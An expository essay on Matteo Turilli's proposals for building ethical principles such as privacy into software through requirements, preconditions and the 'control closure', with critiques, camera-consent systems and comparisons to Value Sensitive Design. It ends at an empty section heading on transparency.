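# Matteo Turilli on ethics and the practice of software design

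## Who Turilli is and the problem he posed

Matteo Turilli is a computer scientist, trained first as a philosopher, who wrote on the ethics of software design at Oxford between 2006 and 2012. He wanted the ethical principles that bind the people in an organisation to also bind the programs that work beside them. He proposed that designers translate each principle into a requirement on the software, and then into conditions that must hold before the program can act. He set out this proposal most fully in *Ethical protocols design*, a 2007 article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*.

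The proposal draws on Turilli's master's degree in philosophy (Padua, 2003), in which he majored in logic, and his doctorate in computer science (Oxford, 2009). The dates come from *Matteo Turilli*, the profile on the website of IE University, his present employer. From 2006 he held an Oxford scholarship for work on the ethical, legal and institutional side of grid computing, in which researchers at many institutions pool their machines and data. Rutgers University's *Matteo Turilli* lists the scholarship among his honours. That setting helps to explain his preoccupation with distributed systems, where no single person or machine oversees everything that happens to a piece of data. His doctoral work took the question to working developers. It shares its title with a 2008 chapter and with a talk he gave at Oxford, *Ethics and the practice of software design* (2009).

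At Oxford he also belonged to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's Information Ethics Group, which brought computer scientists and philosophers together. Information ethics deals with the moral problems that arise when people and machines create, store, share and use information. Privacy is the standard example. A leaked medical record wrongs the patient because of what strangers can now learn, even if the patient suffers no physical harm. The group treated such questions as one part of a wider philosophy of information, and its page, the University of Oxford's *Oxford University Research Group on the Philosophy of Information*, lists logic and computer science among the methods.

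Turilli's later career has been in high-performance computing. He moved to Rutgers in 2013 and worked there on middleware, the software that sits between scientists' programs and the supercomputers that run them. Since 2025 he has been an associate professor at IE University in Spain.

### How software is designed

Turilli's argument depends on the point at which designers decide what a program will do. His recurring example is an automated pharmacy system, a robot that stores and hands out drugs in a hospital dispensary. Such robots were already in use when he wrote, and he cited research from the Royal Wolverhampton Hospitals in England, where one had cut dispensing errors by 16 per cent.

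Design starts with requirements, which describe the system from its users' point of view. A functional requirement specifies what the system must do, but not how. For example, the pharmacy robot must refrigerate the medicines, but it can use any machinery that keeps them cold. A non-functional requirement specifies a property that users care about but that isn't part of the robot's task, such as protection against intruders who might contaminate the drugs. Constraints come from the place where the system will run. If a hospital requires every patient record to be encrypted, the robot must comply.

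That last example already involves some ethics, since the hospital orders encryption to protect its patients' privacy. But the designers receive only a technical instruction, and they don't have to ask what privacy requires of the robot's other operations, such as printing labels or passing records to another department. Designers in 2007 did build ethically motivated features into software, but Turilli's complaint was that they lacked a method for working out everything a principle implies for a given system.

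In the next stage, specification, the designers divide the system into components and describe how each behaves and what it passes to the others. Turilli's robot has an unpacking unit, a refrigerator, a dispenser, a labeller, a waste collector and a unit that manages information. The specification of the unpacking unit might require it to accept boxes within a certain range of sizes, read the information on the package and send it to the information unit, throw away the packaging and move the medicine to the dispenser. In the implementation stage, engineers refine these descriptions until they can build from them. Finally, they test whether the result matches the specification. In practice the stages overlap, and designers revise requirements late in a project.

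By the time engineers implement a system, their choices are mostly about efficiency. They pick one algorithm or material over another because it is cheaper, faster or lasts longer. At that point there is no obvious way to add an ethical principle that the design has left out. Turilli concluded that ethical principles have to be included in the requirements and the specification, because those stages determine the system's behaviour.

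The pharmacy robot also gave Turilli a first example of inconsistency, though one that had nothing to do with ethics. Early models could not handle the packages in which drug companies normally shipped their products, so hospitals ran an automated procedure and a manual one side by side, with robots and people doing the same job under different rules. The hospitals then had to invent hybrid procedures to join the two, which added complexity and expense.

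### Actors, agents and individuals

Turilli used the term "heterogeneous organisation" for any organisation in which people and autonomous technology work together. The term covers companies, research institutes and society as a whole. He sorted the members of such an organisation by what they can do, regardless of what they are made of.

An actor takes in inputs, produces outputs and performs operations without direct intervention from anything else. An aeroplane's autopilot is an actor because it flies the plane and responds to conditions on its own. A fax machine or a pocket calculator is not, because it makes a person's work faster but does nothing unless someone operates it. An agent is an actor that can also change the rules it follows. Turilli's example is a thermostat with machine learning, which adjusts the heating like any other thermostat but also learns to tell warm seasons from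 cold ones and learns what the tenants prefer. Whole companies and single human beings also count as agents. An individual is an agent that also understands meaning. The individuals of a business are its employees, customers, managers and owners.

The first two definitions adapt earlier work from the same Oxford group. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) gave three marks of an agent: it changes state in response to a stimulus, it can change state without one, and it can change the rules by which its state changes. Turilli's actor has the first two marks and his agent has all three. Floridi and Sanders also argued that something can do good or evil without having a mind, free will or responsibility. This let Turilli discuss the ethical conduct of a bank's software without first deciding whether the software has an inner life.

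He also took the idea of a level of abstraction from the same source. It is the degree of detail at which someone describes a system. An autopilot can be described coarsely as a single actor that flies a plane, or more finely as several actors that each handle part of the flying. The pharmacy robot can likewise be described as one process that turns boxed medicines into prescriptions, or as five processes that unpack, refrigerate, label, record and dispense. Neither description is the only true one, and which is useful depends on what the designer needs to control. The choice matters because designers must decide what the parts of a system are before they can make rules about what each part may do. The level can even affect whether something is an agent. The tenants see a learning thermostat that changes its rules, while an engineer who counts the learning algorithm among those rules sees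 one fixed procedure.

Turilli still needed a way to tell individuals from other agents, and he chose the frame problem. He wrote that the problem does not affect true individuals and that ordinary agents cannot overcome it.

The problem comes from attempts in the 1960s to make computers reason about actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. After someone paints an object, it has the new colour; after someone moves an object, it has the new position. If someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden, there is obviously now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add rules about what each action leaves unchanged, but *M* actions and *N*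 properties require almost *M* × *N* of them. Logicians have more or less solved this narrow problem by finding ways to state, as a general rule, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they have changed.

Philosophers saw a larger difficulty behind it, which is how a reasoner can attend only to what is relevant when almost anything could be. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is, and it can ignore the teapot. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Giving the robot a list of what matters in each context does not help much, because the robot must first recognise which context it is in, and it can do that only from features that are relevant in some contexts and not in others.

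Turilli did not specify which of the two problems he meant, but it must be the larger one, since solutions to the narrow one existed before 2007. Even on that reading, "not affected" overstates human ability, because people regularly fail to foresee consequences that they had all the information to work out. He believed at the time that only living, thinking beings passed the test, though he allowed that an artefact might in principle.

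Current AI has made that belief hard to hold in its original form. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave 13 language models a list of ten things happening in a city and asked which mattered for a walk to the library. Several commercial models scored consistently high. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of reasoning about actions, still reports errors of the old kind. In one example, a model registered that the block just placed on the table was clear but missed that another block was clear too. Even success at such tasks would not show that a model grasps meaning if Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) are right in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that such models have no direct access to the world and rely on text to which people have already given meaning. Turilli had assumed that a sense of relevance and a grasp of meaning go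 together, but a system may have one without the other.

### The ethical consistency problem

People who work in an organisation bring principles with them or accept them when they join. Some of these principles are personal, such as an engineer's refusal to work on weapons. Others come from law or from a company's code of conduct, which may forbid discrimination. Software does a growing share of the same work, but it does not acquire principles through upbringing or by agreeing to a code of conduct. Turilli called the resulting difficulty the ethical consistency problem and stated it like a mathematical problem.

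Given:

1. a heterogeneous organisation, with actors, agents and individuals in it, and
2. a set of ethical principles that constrain the individuals,

he asked how those principles can constrain the actors and agents as well, so that the conduct of the organisation as a whole is ethically consistent.

Turilli took the principles as given and did not say which ones an organisation should adopt. A firm with bad principles could therefore fully solve the problem by making its software follow the same bad principles as its staff. He also assumed that an actor ought to behave as an individual would in the same situation. At the end of the article he admitted that this is only one form of consistency, and that it may sometimes be better to leave the ethics entirely to people and keep the machines neutral.

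His main illustration is identity theft, in which a criminal uses stolen personal data to pass as the victim and obtain credit cards or loans. The example was topical. A survey released by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2003 estimated that 27.3 million Americans had been victims since 1997, including 9.9 million in 2002, and put the losses at $48 billion for businesses and $5 billion for consumers. Turilli named two main causes. The first was poor identification procedures, which governments and companies hoped to address with biometrics. The second was the scattering of personal data, for which he saw no comparable remedy. People have to give out their details to open bank accounts, pay taxes and use a card in a restaurant, and the data then sit in computers outside their control.

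Turilli claimed that regulations which constrain individuals do not affect the programs working on the same data. For example, a bank clerk who handles a customer's file must follow rules on what to look at, what to copy and whom to tell. Overnight, one program copies the file to another database and a second sends it to a partner company, and neither treats a home address any differently from a branch's opening hours. As a statement about law, Turilli's claim goes too far, since the bank may well be liable for what its software does. But liability comes after the event, and nothing in the program stops it from making the copy, whereas a conscientious clerk would have stopped. The example is weaker as a case of software doing wrong, because if the data is stolen, the thief is a person who breaks the law on purpose and the programs only make the theft easier. It better shows the gap between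 the constraints on people and those on programs.

Turilli illustrated the damage that automation can do when it lacks the relevant constraints with Black Monday, 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day. He blamed trading programs that left out crucial features of the market and could not follow the complex rules that govern trading in unusual situations. He noted that the causes of the crash remain in dispute, but reported general agreement that oversimplified automation was a major factor.

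Under portfolio insurance, a computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in stocks at each price level, with less in stocks as prices fell. One fund can protect itself this way, but when many funds sell at once, they push prices down further, which leads the models to call for more selling. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, reports that the ten largest sellers made up half of the futures volume on the day of the crash, excluding market makers, and that many of them provided portfolio insurance. A newspaper had printed a warning about this cycle of selling a week earlier.

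Turilli's caution was justified, and "general agreement" may be a little strong. Carlson writes only that some have argued that program trading helped to overwhelm the system, and also cites record margin calls on investors with losing positions and the difficulty of getting reliable information. Bernhardt and Eckblad point out in *Stock Market Crash of 1987* that markets in and around Asia were plunging before New York opened. Also, not all the "trading actors" were very autonomous. Portfolio insurers ran their models from time to time and then traded in batches.

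Turilli's use of the case has a further difficulty. Each model did roughly what its designers had specified, and the harm came from many of them doing it together, so a better rule inside any one of them would have achieved little. The reform that followed applied to the whole market. Exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading for a time when prices fall too far. On the New York Stock Exchange, the thresholds are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500 index. A sale now depends on the state of the whole market as well as on the seller's own model. Turilli did not discuss circuit breakers, but his solution to the consistency problem, based on what he called the control closure, also makes an operation depend on the state of something other than the program that performs it.

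## Turning principles into preconditions: the 2007 method

Turilli presented an early version of his method at a conference on computing and philosophy in Trondheim in June 2006, and published the full version in 2007. The method has three steps. Designers first translate an ethical principle into an ethical requirement, which limits what any system of a given kind may do. They then write an ethical protocol, which specifies the operations of one particular system so that they meet the requirement. Finally, engineers refine the protocol into code, as they would any other specification.

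In the code, a principle becomes a precondition, which must hold before an operation can run. For example, a bank's program might copy a customer's file only if the customer has agreed. A clerk can knowingly break this rule and face the consequences, but the program cannot make the copy without the customer's agreement. Turilli acknowledged that principles built in this way bind software much more tightly than they bind people, and concluded that designers should carefully examine any principle they build in.

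To translate a principle, the designer splits it into the types of thing it concerns (which Turilli called "observables"), a class of operations, and a normative constraint on those operations. For copyright, the observables are copyright holders, their products and everybody else. The operations are all those that exploit a product, and the constraint bars everybody but the holder from performing them. The principle that nobody may kill has only one type of observable, individuals. Its operations are all those that kill someone, and the constraint forbids them all.

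The observables and operations carry over into the ethical requirement unchanged. The constraint is harder to carry over because a program can check only the values of variables, not a phrase like "exclude other individuals", so Turilli needed a way to restate the constraint in terms of those values.

### The control closure

Turilli modelled an organisation as a distributed system, a collection of processes that run at the same time and coordinate by sending one another messages. A process can be a program, a machine or a person. The processes have no common clock, and any of them can fail while the rest continue. Each process has state variables that record its current condition, such as whether a customer has given consent.

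The control closure of an operation is the set of processes whose state variables the operation needs:

CC(OP) = {p₁, p₂, …, pₙ}

Together, those variables determine the final state the operation produces from a given initial state. The control closure of a process is the union of the closures of its operations.

A student sits a written exam alone, so the closure of that operation contains only the student. The closure of a lesson contains the teacher and the whole class, because the teacher explains while the students listen and ask questions. The closure of an activity can also vary with the conditions. Someone cycling alone needs to know only their own position, but a member of a cycling team has to keep track of everyone else's.

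Turilli used the closure to describe how far an operation is distributed across a system:

- An operation is fully distributed if its closure contains a single process and the closure of every process contains that process itself. The exam is an example, since every student can sit it independently.
- It is partly decentralised if its closure contains at least two processes but not all of them, as when four processes split into two pairs and each pair performs the operation.
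- It is fully centralised if its closure, and that of every process, contains the whole system. The lesson is an example.

"Centralised" here means that no process can act without the state of all the others. The word is slightly confusing, because there need not be anyone at the centre.

The closure also depends on the level of abstraction. For the pharmacy robot, the closure of "deliver a prescription" has one member if the designer treats the robot as a single process and five if the designer treats each of its five tasks as a process.

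Turilli used this tool to rewrite the constraints. For copyright, the closure of any operation that exploits a product must contain only the copyright holder. In his example protocol, the operation of receiving money from sales of the album *Timeless* must have only the musician Sergio Mendes in its closure. Taken strictly, this is too narrow, because receiving the money also depends on a buyer having paid, so the buyer belongs in the closure too. Copyright concerns who may benefit from an operation, but the closure records whose state the operation depends on. For the principle against killing, Turilli made the closure of every killing operation empty, which he equated with a precondition that is always false.

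Turilli developed a related idea, the "ambit" of an action, with the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, who had earlier written with Floridi on the morality of artificial agents. *Dynamics of Control* (Sanders and Turilli 2007) introduced ambit as a measure of how distributed an action is in a system of many agents, regardless of what the action does. The work brought Turilli's approach closer to formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to show that a program meets its specification. Sanders and Turilli used ambit to work step by step from a description of the whole system to a description of what each agent does. For a camera phone, the first description might be that nobody takes a picture without the subject's agreement, and the last would list the messages that the phone and the subject's device have to exchange. They also applied ambit to systems whose structure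 can change while they run, which is relevant to cameras because people walk in and out of view.

### Privacy, data and information

Turilli worked through the principle of privacy in full. Under the definition used in the debate he drew on, a person has informational privacy when, in certain circumstances, other people cannot access certain information about them. He argued that a good definition must also distinguish data from information, because data become information only when someone interprets them.

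Someone who intercepts an encrypted message has the data but cannot read it without the key. People can also get information without seeing the data that record it. Turilli imagined a database that holds three statements: "not A", "A or B", and "B". Anyone who reads the first two can deduce the third. Similarly, if one hospital record shows that a patient is on either the heart ward or the cancer ward, and another shows that they are not on the heart ward, anyone who reads both can tell that the patient is on the cancer ward without opening that ward's files.

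Turilli therefore defined generalised informational privacy as a person's right not to have their own data used to extract information without their consent. Intercepting the encrypted message does not violate this right, but deducing the patient's ward without permission does. The words "own data" leave some cases unclear. If a man publishes his genetic test results, other people can learn something about his brother from data that are not obviously the brother's.

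To turn the principle into a requirement, Turilli took an owner O and the owner's data as observables. The operations are all those that take the data as input and return the information it contains. The words "without their consent" express the constraint, which he translated in two ways, one strong and one relaxed.

- **Strong:** for every such operation OP, the owner O must belong to CC(OP).
- **Relaxed:** O must belong to CC(OP) only if OP extracts relevant information.

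His example for the relaxed version is a supermarket loyalty card, which lets the shop link a customer's identity to every item they buy. Under the strong requirement, the shop has to involve the customer before it extracts anything from the data. Under the relaxed one, it needs consent to extract the customer's identity but can study their shopping habits without it.

The relaxed requirement is more practical, since a shop has ordinary reasons to want to know which products sell together. But Turilli did not explain how to decide which information is relevant, and his own point about deduction makes it hard to justify the distinction he drew. A shopping list without a name can still suggest that someone is pregnant or diabetic, and adding the times and the branch may be enough to identify them. A designer would have to consider both what an operation returns and what people could later infer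 from it.

### Three camera phones

Turilli used camera phones as his example for the final step, from requirement to protocol. They were new but already a common source of complaints, and some gyms, night clubs and government offices banned them. He treated the subject of a picture as the owner of the information in it, so the requirement is that the subject must belong to the control closure of taking a picture. He compared three designs as an illustration, not as a blueprint for a real product.

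| Design | What the phone does when the user presses the button | Control closure | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent phone | Saves a picture | {phone, user} | No |
| Noisy phone | Makes an audible noise and saves a picture | {phone, user} | No |
| Consent phone | Connects to the subject's policy device and saves a picture only if the policy is "allow" | {phone, user, subject} | Yes |

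The noisy phone is the most interesting of these, because Japan and Korea required phones sold there to make a camera-like noise. The phone takes the picture whatever the subject does, so its closure is the same set as the silent phone's, even though the noise looks like a privacy feature. The subject has to notice the noise and confront the user. As Turilli put it, the design fully outsources respect for privacy to the person in the picture.

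The comparison still applies to camera glasses. Pogorelec reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (2026) that Google's glasses have a recording light and block capture if it is covered. This makes secret recording harder, but the light adds only the state of the glasses to the closure. The glasses also have a face redaction feature. Warnings may work less well on glasses than on phones. In the European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the EU's privacy regulators warned that such devices allow almost invisible recording because they are hard to tell from ordinary eyewear.

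Turilli compared the consent phone to Safe Haven, a transmitter that Iceberg Systems had proposed in 2003. It switched off the cameras of nearby phones and left their other functions working. Its range was 100 to 300 metres, according to Electronic Design's *System Jams Unwanted Camera Phone Pictures* (2003). It worked only on phones with a special receiver, so Iceberg needed the cooperation of handset makers, as the legal news service Out-Law pointed out.

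The comparison is less close than Turilli suggested. Whoever runs the building controls the transmitter, so whether the camera works depends only on the place. The person being photographed cannot allow a picture inside the zone or refuse one outside it. Safe Haven therefore fails Turilli's own requirement in the same way as the noisy phone.

### Where the closure test goes wrong

Suppose a manufacturer changes the consent phone so that it takes a picture only when the subject's device returns "deny". The control closure is still {phone, user, subject}, so the phone passes the test even though it does the opposite of what the subject wants. The closure lists whose variables an operation depends on, but not the values those variables must have. A condition and its negation always depend on the same variables, so they have the same closure.

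The empty closure has the same problem. Turilli could use it to forbid killing because a precondition that is always false depends on no variables, but so does a precondition that is always true. Earlier in the article, he described an operation with an empty closure as one that runs without access to any state variables. By that definition, a weapon that fires regardless of who is in front of it and what anyone has ordered would satisfy the requirement.

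The result can also depend on where the hospital stores the consent. Suppose a patient signs a form, the hospital records this in its database, and a research program checks the database before it reads the patient's file. The closure contains the program and the database but arguably not the patient, because the operation consults no part of the patient's current state. The operation would then fail the strong requirement even though the patient has agreed. The designer could count the database entry as one of the patient's own state variables, but then an outdated or mistaken entry would also put the patient in the closure.

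The subject arguably belongs even in the closure of the silent phone, because the definition covers every variable that determines the final state, and the picture in the phone's memory depends on the subject's face and where they are standing. Turilli's verdict on the silent phone is correct only if a person's appearance is not one of their state variables. That is a reasonable modelling choice, but the definition does not require it.

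Finally, it is unclear what the consent phone does when the subject has no policy device. Read literally, the protocol saves a picture only after an "allow", so the phone could not photograph such a person. But Turilli also wrote that subjects could activate their device only when a picture might capture relevant information. This implies that the camera works normally when no device is active, so people without one would be unprotected.

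Most of these faults disappear if the requirement states the condition itself. It could allow an operation to extract information from a person's data only if that person's consent to it equals one, and set the value to zero until the person changes it. The phone that takes a picture on "deny" then fails the requirement, because it runs on the wrong value. The rule against killing becomes the precondition "false", which nobody can mistake for "true". Consent can be stored in a phone or in a hospital database, as long as the entry comes from the patient. People without a device keep a value of zero, so they are protected, although this would make it difficult to photograph a busy street.

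Turilli already had most of what this repair needs. He mentioned a customer's "consent" variable that must be set to one before a program can extract information, and the protocol for the consent phone specifies "allow". His mistake was to require only membership of the closure and specify the value only in the examples. The closure is still useful as an early check, because an operation that depends on nothing about the subject cannot depend on their consent, as long as the designer counts a person's consent record as part of their state.

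An explicit precondition does not guarantee that the variable reflects what the person wants, because a program can check that the value is one but not whether the person understood the question or felt free to refuse. A camera also has to read the value for the right person. The consent phone does this by connecting to the subject's device, which works only if the phone can identify which nearby device belongs to the person in the picture.

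### Cameras that check for consent

Researchers have since built systems that resemble the consent phone, and matching people to their preferences has been one of the main difficulties. Aditya, Sen and colleagues (2016) designed *I-Pic*, in which bystanders' phones broadcast an encrypted photo policy over Bluetooth. They pointed out that a camera that received only the policies would have to follow the strictest one in range, even if the person who set it was not in the picture. I-Pic therefore also compares the faces in a photograph with those of registered users nearby, using cryptography so that the camera can read a person's policy only if that person is in the picture. It blurs any face it cannot match, including those of people who have no device or have never heard of I-Pic.

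In a test on 120 photographs containing 687 faces, I-Pic handled 86 per cent of the faces according to policy. Most failures happened because the software did not detect a face and so did not blur it. The researchers assigned most of the policies themselves, many of them at random, so the figure measures the software's accuracy and not whether real bystanders were satisfied. Blurring by default also meant that only 55 of the photographs kept everything the photographer could have wanted within the subjects' policies.

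Aditya and colleagues also surveyed 227 people about being photographed in different places, and only about 13 per cent gave the same answer for every place. This supports Turilli's choice to have the phone check the subject's policy at the moment of the picture, since a single permanent setting would suit few people. But I-Pic depends on willing photographers, and the researchers did not try to stop anyone from using a different camera.

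I-Pic users have to register photographs of their faces, which is an awkward thing to ask of people who want privacy. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, avoided this by having bystanders signal directly to the camera, with a swipe of the hand, a flashing LED or a radio tag. The camera, in this case a smartphone, checks that the signal comes from about the same distance as the face. Each method had drawbacks:

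- The hand gesture took about a fifth of a second to register but worked only within three metres, and the system sometimes saw gestures that nobody had made.
- The LED worked at up to ten metres, but at that distance its accuracy fell to 65 per cent in bright light.
- The radio tag was correct in 85 to 100 per cent of trials and unaffected by lighting, but took about two seconds.

BLINDSPOT leaves faces visible until someone signals otherwise, so it doesn't protect people who don't know about it. Like Safe Haven two decades earlier, it would also need manufacturers to agree on a standard.

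Umair, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, came closer to a consent variable that starts at zero. Their design for camera glasses covers every person it detects with a grey rectangle before the glasses save or send the video. The rectangle hides the whole body because clothing, build and gait can identify someone whose face is blurred. The system keeps an encrypted copy of what it covers, and a trusted third party releases the key only if the person approves. People still have to register their faces to give consent, but those who don't register stay hidden.

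In tests, the rectangles covered 98.5 per cent of the pixels showing people, though this fell to 88 per cent when the wearer's head moved quickly. Processing is still too slow, taking more than twenty seconds for ten seconds of video on a small computer standing in for the glasses. Umair and colleagues tested the masking and encryption, but they took the procedure for asking and recording consent from an earlier system and did not re-evaluate it.

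## Ethics in the work of designers: Turilli's writing from 2008 to 2012

The 2007 method starts after someone has given the designer an ethical principle. Over the next few years, Turilli paid more attention to the designers, including how they find out which principles matter for a system and why a professional code of conduct does not identify those principles for them.

### The 2008 chapter

Turilli's chapter "Ethics and the practice of software design" originated at a June 2007 conference at the University of Twente. It appeared in 2008 in *Current Issues in Computing and Philosophy*, which collected eighteen of the more than eighty conference papers. The chapter reviews earlier work on computer ethics and professional ethics. Its abstract lists the four stages of the argument but gives little of the reasoning.

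Turilli first argued that ethical questions about software are fundamentally questions about information, and so need a branch of ethics devoted to information. Privacy was again his main example.

Next, he argued that understanding the ethical nature of a piece of software requires studying its designers, its users and its "patients", the philosophers' term for those on the receiving end of an action, as well as the software itself. For example, a program that matches names to addresses can help a pharmacy deliver medicine or a stalker find a victim. This broadened the approach of the 2007 article, which had concentrated on the conditions under which a program's operations may run.

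The third stage concerned autonomous software, which Turilli thought was changing how people use and perceive computing and raising new ethical challenges for engineers. Engineers who build a word processor can leave most of the ethical decisions to the person who writes with it, but those who build a program that approves loans have to make some of these decisions in advance, because a person may not review each case.

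Finally, Turilli argued that professional codes of practice have limits and that it is best to embed ethical considerations directly in the practice of design. One limit, which follows from his earlier work, is that a code of practice binds the engineer and not the program. An engineer can sincerely accept a duty to respect privacy and still not know which of a program's operations need a patient's consent.

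The best-known codes come from two professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE. According to *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), computer scientists widely accept both, but it is still unclear whether and how well the software industry has adopted them. Even so, a code can help an engineer who thinks that a product should not exist, while a method for specifying the product cannot.

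### Value Sensitive Design

The chapter also considers Value Sensitive Design, a method that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. The fullest early account is by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. They define a value broadly, as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Designers who use the method move back and forth between three kinds of investigation:

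- **Conceptual:** they work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean.
- **Empirical:** they interview, survey or observe people to learn how they understand the values and how they respond to a design.
- **Technical:** they examine how existing technology supports or hinders a value, or build something that supports it better.

An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers began with informed consent and drew on the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for research on human subjects, to arrive at five criteria. The website must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them, be free from coercion, be competent to decide and have a clear opportunity to accept or decline.

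They then used these criteria to assess versions of the browsers Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999. By 1999 the browsers showed users more about cookies, but not what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and they still accepted every cookie by default. Internet Explorer users who objected to third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

The researchers next redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green, and users could click an entry to manage that cookie. While evaluating this design, they realised that their five criteria were incomplete. Users who face constant questions about trivial matters may be numb by the time an important one comes up, or may answer everything by rote. The researchers therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal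 distraction.

Turilli's 2007 method could easily miss this problem, because a program that asked the owner of the data for permission fifty times a day would satisfy his strong privacy requirement. The consent phone avoids the nuisance because the subject's device answers automatically, but then the subject may never have thought about the picture.

### How the two methods compare

In Turilli's 2007 method, the values come from the organisation, whereas Friedman and colleagues have designers look for values among everyone the system affects, including "indirect stakeholders" who never use it. Their example is medical records software, which developers have often designed around insurers, hospitals and doctors, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

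They do not leave everything to the stakeholders, however. One of their projects was UrbanSim, a program that predicts how a city will grow under different policies. Its designers committed themselves from the start to fairness, accountability and democracy. They treated other values, such as affordable housing and property rights, as mattering only to some stakeholders, and let users compare policies by the ones they cared about.

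The methods also differ when values conflict. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat most conflicts as constraints on the design rather than as a choice between two options. Suppose a hospital wants to protect patients' privacy but also needs to treat people who arrive unconscious. The designers could let doctors open a record without consent in an emergency, provided that every use is logged and the patient is told afterwards. If there is no such compromise, the stakeholders have to discuss what they can accept.

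In Turilli's method, each principle adds a precondition, and the program can act only if all of them hold. Two prohibitions can therefore never contradict each other, but together they can stop the program from acting when it should. A strict consent rule would prevent the doctors from checking an unconscious patient for allergies. The designer could write an exception into the rule, but the method does not specify when to do so. Preconditions also cannot express a duty to act, because they can only block an operation.

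Turilli's designer ends up with a specification that engineers can check the code against. A designer who follows Friedman and colleagues ends up with a working design and some evidence of how people respond to it. That evidence covers things that are hard to specify formally, such as whether users understand what they are agreeing to, but it does not guarantee what the program will do.

The methods can overlap. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) used Value Sensitive Design to produce a specification for model cards, the documents in which developers describe an AI model. The researchers studied popular model repositories and watched how people worked with the documentation. They then condensed existing guidance into a few constraints, such as that a card must back its claims with verifiable evidence, and turned these into a format that engineers can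 partly automate.

### Whose values count

In 2011, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected to Value Sensitive Design on the grounds that asking people what they value does not settle what they ought to value. According to *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025), Manders-Huits argued that the method cannot distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Manders-Huits and two other critics, Jacobs and Huldtgren, concluded that designers should combine the method with an explicit ethical theory.

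Another project from Friedman's group illustrates the difficulty. The researchers tested whether a large screen with a live outdoor view could stand in for an office window. The view might improve the office worker's health and mood, but it also showed people in the plaza outside who did not know they were on camera. The researchers surveyed 750 people in the plaza and found that more women than men were concerned about privacy. A survey cannot determine whether a worker's comfort justifies filming strangers, or how many objections should be enough to stop it. Anders Albrechtslund discussed the same screen in an article whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, and noted that it had turned out to be a potential surveillance tool.

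Friedman and colleagues wrote before Manders-Huits's article, but they partly answer it. They accept that facts about what people want do not imply what is right. They also give special weight to values with ethical import and list thirteen of them, including privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias. The UrbanSim team's commitment to fairness did not depend on a stakeholder vote.

This shows that the method does not treat every whim as a moral value, but it does not explain how to choose between two moral values. The list is only a prompt for designers. The researchers do claim that people everywhere hold certain values, but they present this as a finding of psychology and anthropology, not as a philosophical argument. They refer to moral theories based on duties, consequences and virtues without choosing among them, although these theories can lead to different answers. Someone who judges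 by consequences might allow researchers to search medical records without consent if this would reveal a drug's dangerous side effects, while someone who puts duties first might refuse.

A different defence of Value Sensitive Design is that its critics expect too much of a design method. Brey (2009), a philosopher who co-edited the volume that includes Turilli's chapter, classified it as an approach within computer science, not ethics. If he is right, the lack of a moral theory is not a defect in the method, but its users still have to get one from elsewhere. Designers who use Turilli's method have to do the same, because it also takes its principles as given.

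Researchers have kept using Value Sensitive Design despite the dispute. Shilton (2018), in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, reviewed thirty years of work on values in design and found that researchers still disagreed about whose values to consider. Recent projects apply the approach to AI. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), for example, examines how AI might help or hinder people who pray. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* turns to virtue ethics for the explicit theory that critics demanded.

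### Fieldwork with developers and medical researchers

In a seminar at Oxford on 27 February 2009, Turilli presented two exploratory case studies on how developers and users think about ethics and cope with ethical requirements in their jobs. One was with the core developers of a project called VOTES, and the other was with a medical research team.

VOTES stands for Virtual Organisations for Trials and Epidemiological Studies. Sinnott, Stell and Ajayi (2006) describe it in *Initial experiences in developing e-health solutions across Scotland* as a three-year project that began in September 2005 with funding from Britain's Medical Research Council. Oxford, Glasgow and three other universities were building software to help researchers recruit participants for clinical trials, collect data about them and manage the studies. This required linking the records of family doctors, hospitals and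 disease registries, each with its own access rules.

The developers therefore faced ethical questions from the start. Sinnott and colleagues called ethical approval for the use of patient data arguably the greatest hurdle. They also planned to write access rules into the software. In one example, a clinician at a trial's national centre could see all the data on participants in that country except which treatment each had received. The clinician could see only summaries for other countries. The system would reject any query that broke the rules and log it for investigation.

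This rule is already a precondition in Turilli's sense, but it depends on the clinician's job and the participant's country, not on whether the participant has agreed. The developers believed that patients should have the chance to consent, so presumably they would be asked at another stage. Under Turilli's privacy requirement, the query itself would have to depend on the patient.

Besides worrying about privacy, the developers warned that software could be very dangerous if it added laboratory results to a patient's record without the family doctor's knowledge, because the results can contain errors. In Turilli's terms, the doctor belongs in the control closure of that operation.

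In the second half of the seminar, Turilli moved from his findings to the control closure, a way of translating ethical requirements into specifications. The announcement gives the aims of the case studies but not their results, and his 2009 paper on transparency does not report them either. One would expect to find them in his doctoral thesis, which the computer science bibliography dblp lists under 2012, although his profile at IE University dates the doctorate to 2009. Without the results, the fieldwork shows that he thought it important to ask developers about ethics, but not what they told him or whether they wanted a method like his.

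### Transparency as a pro-ethical condition

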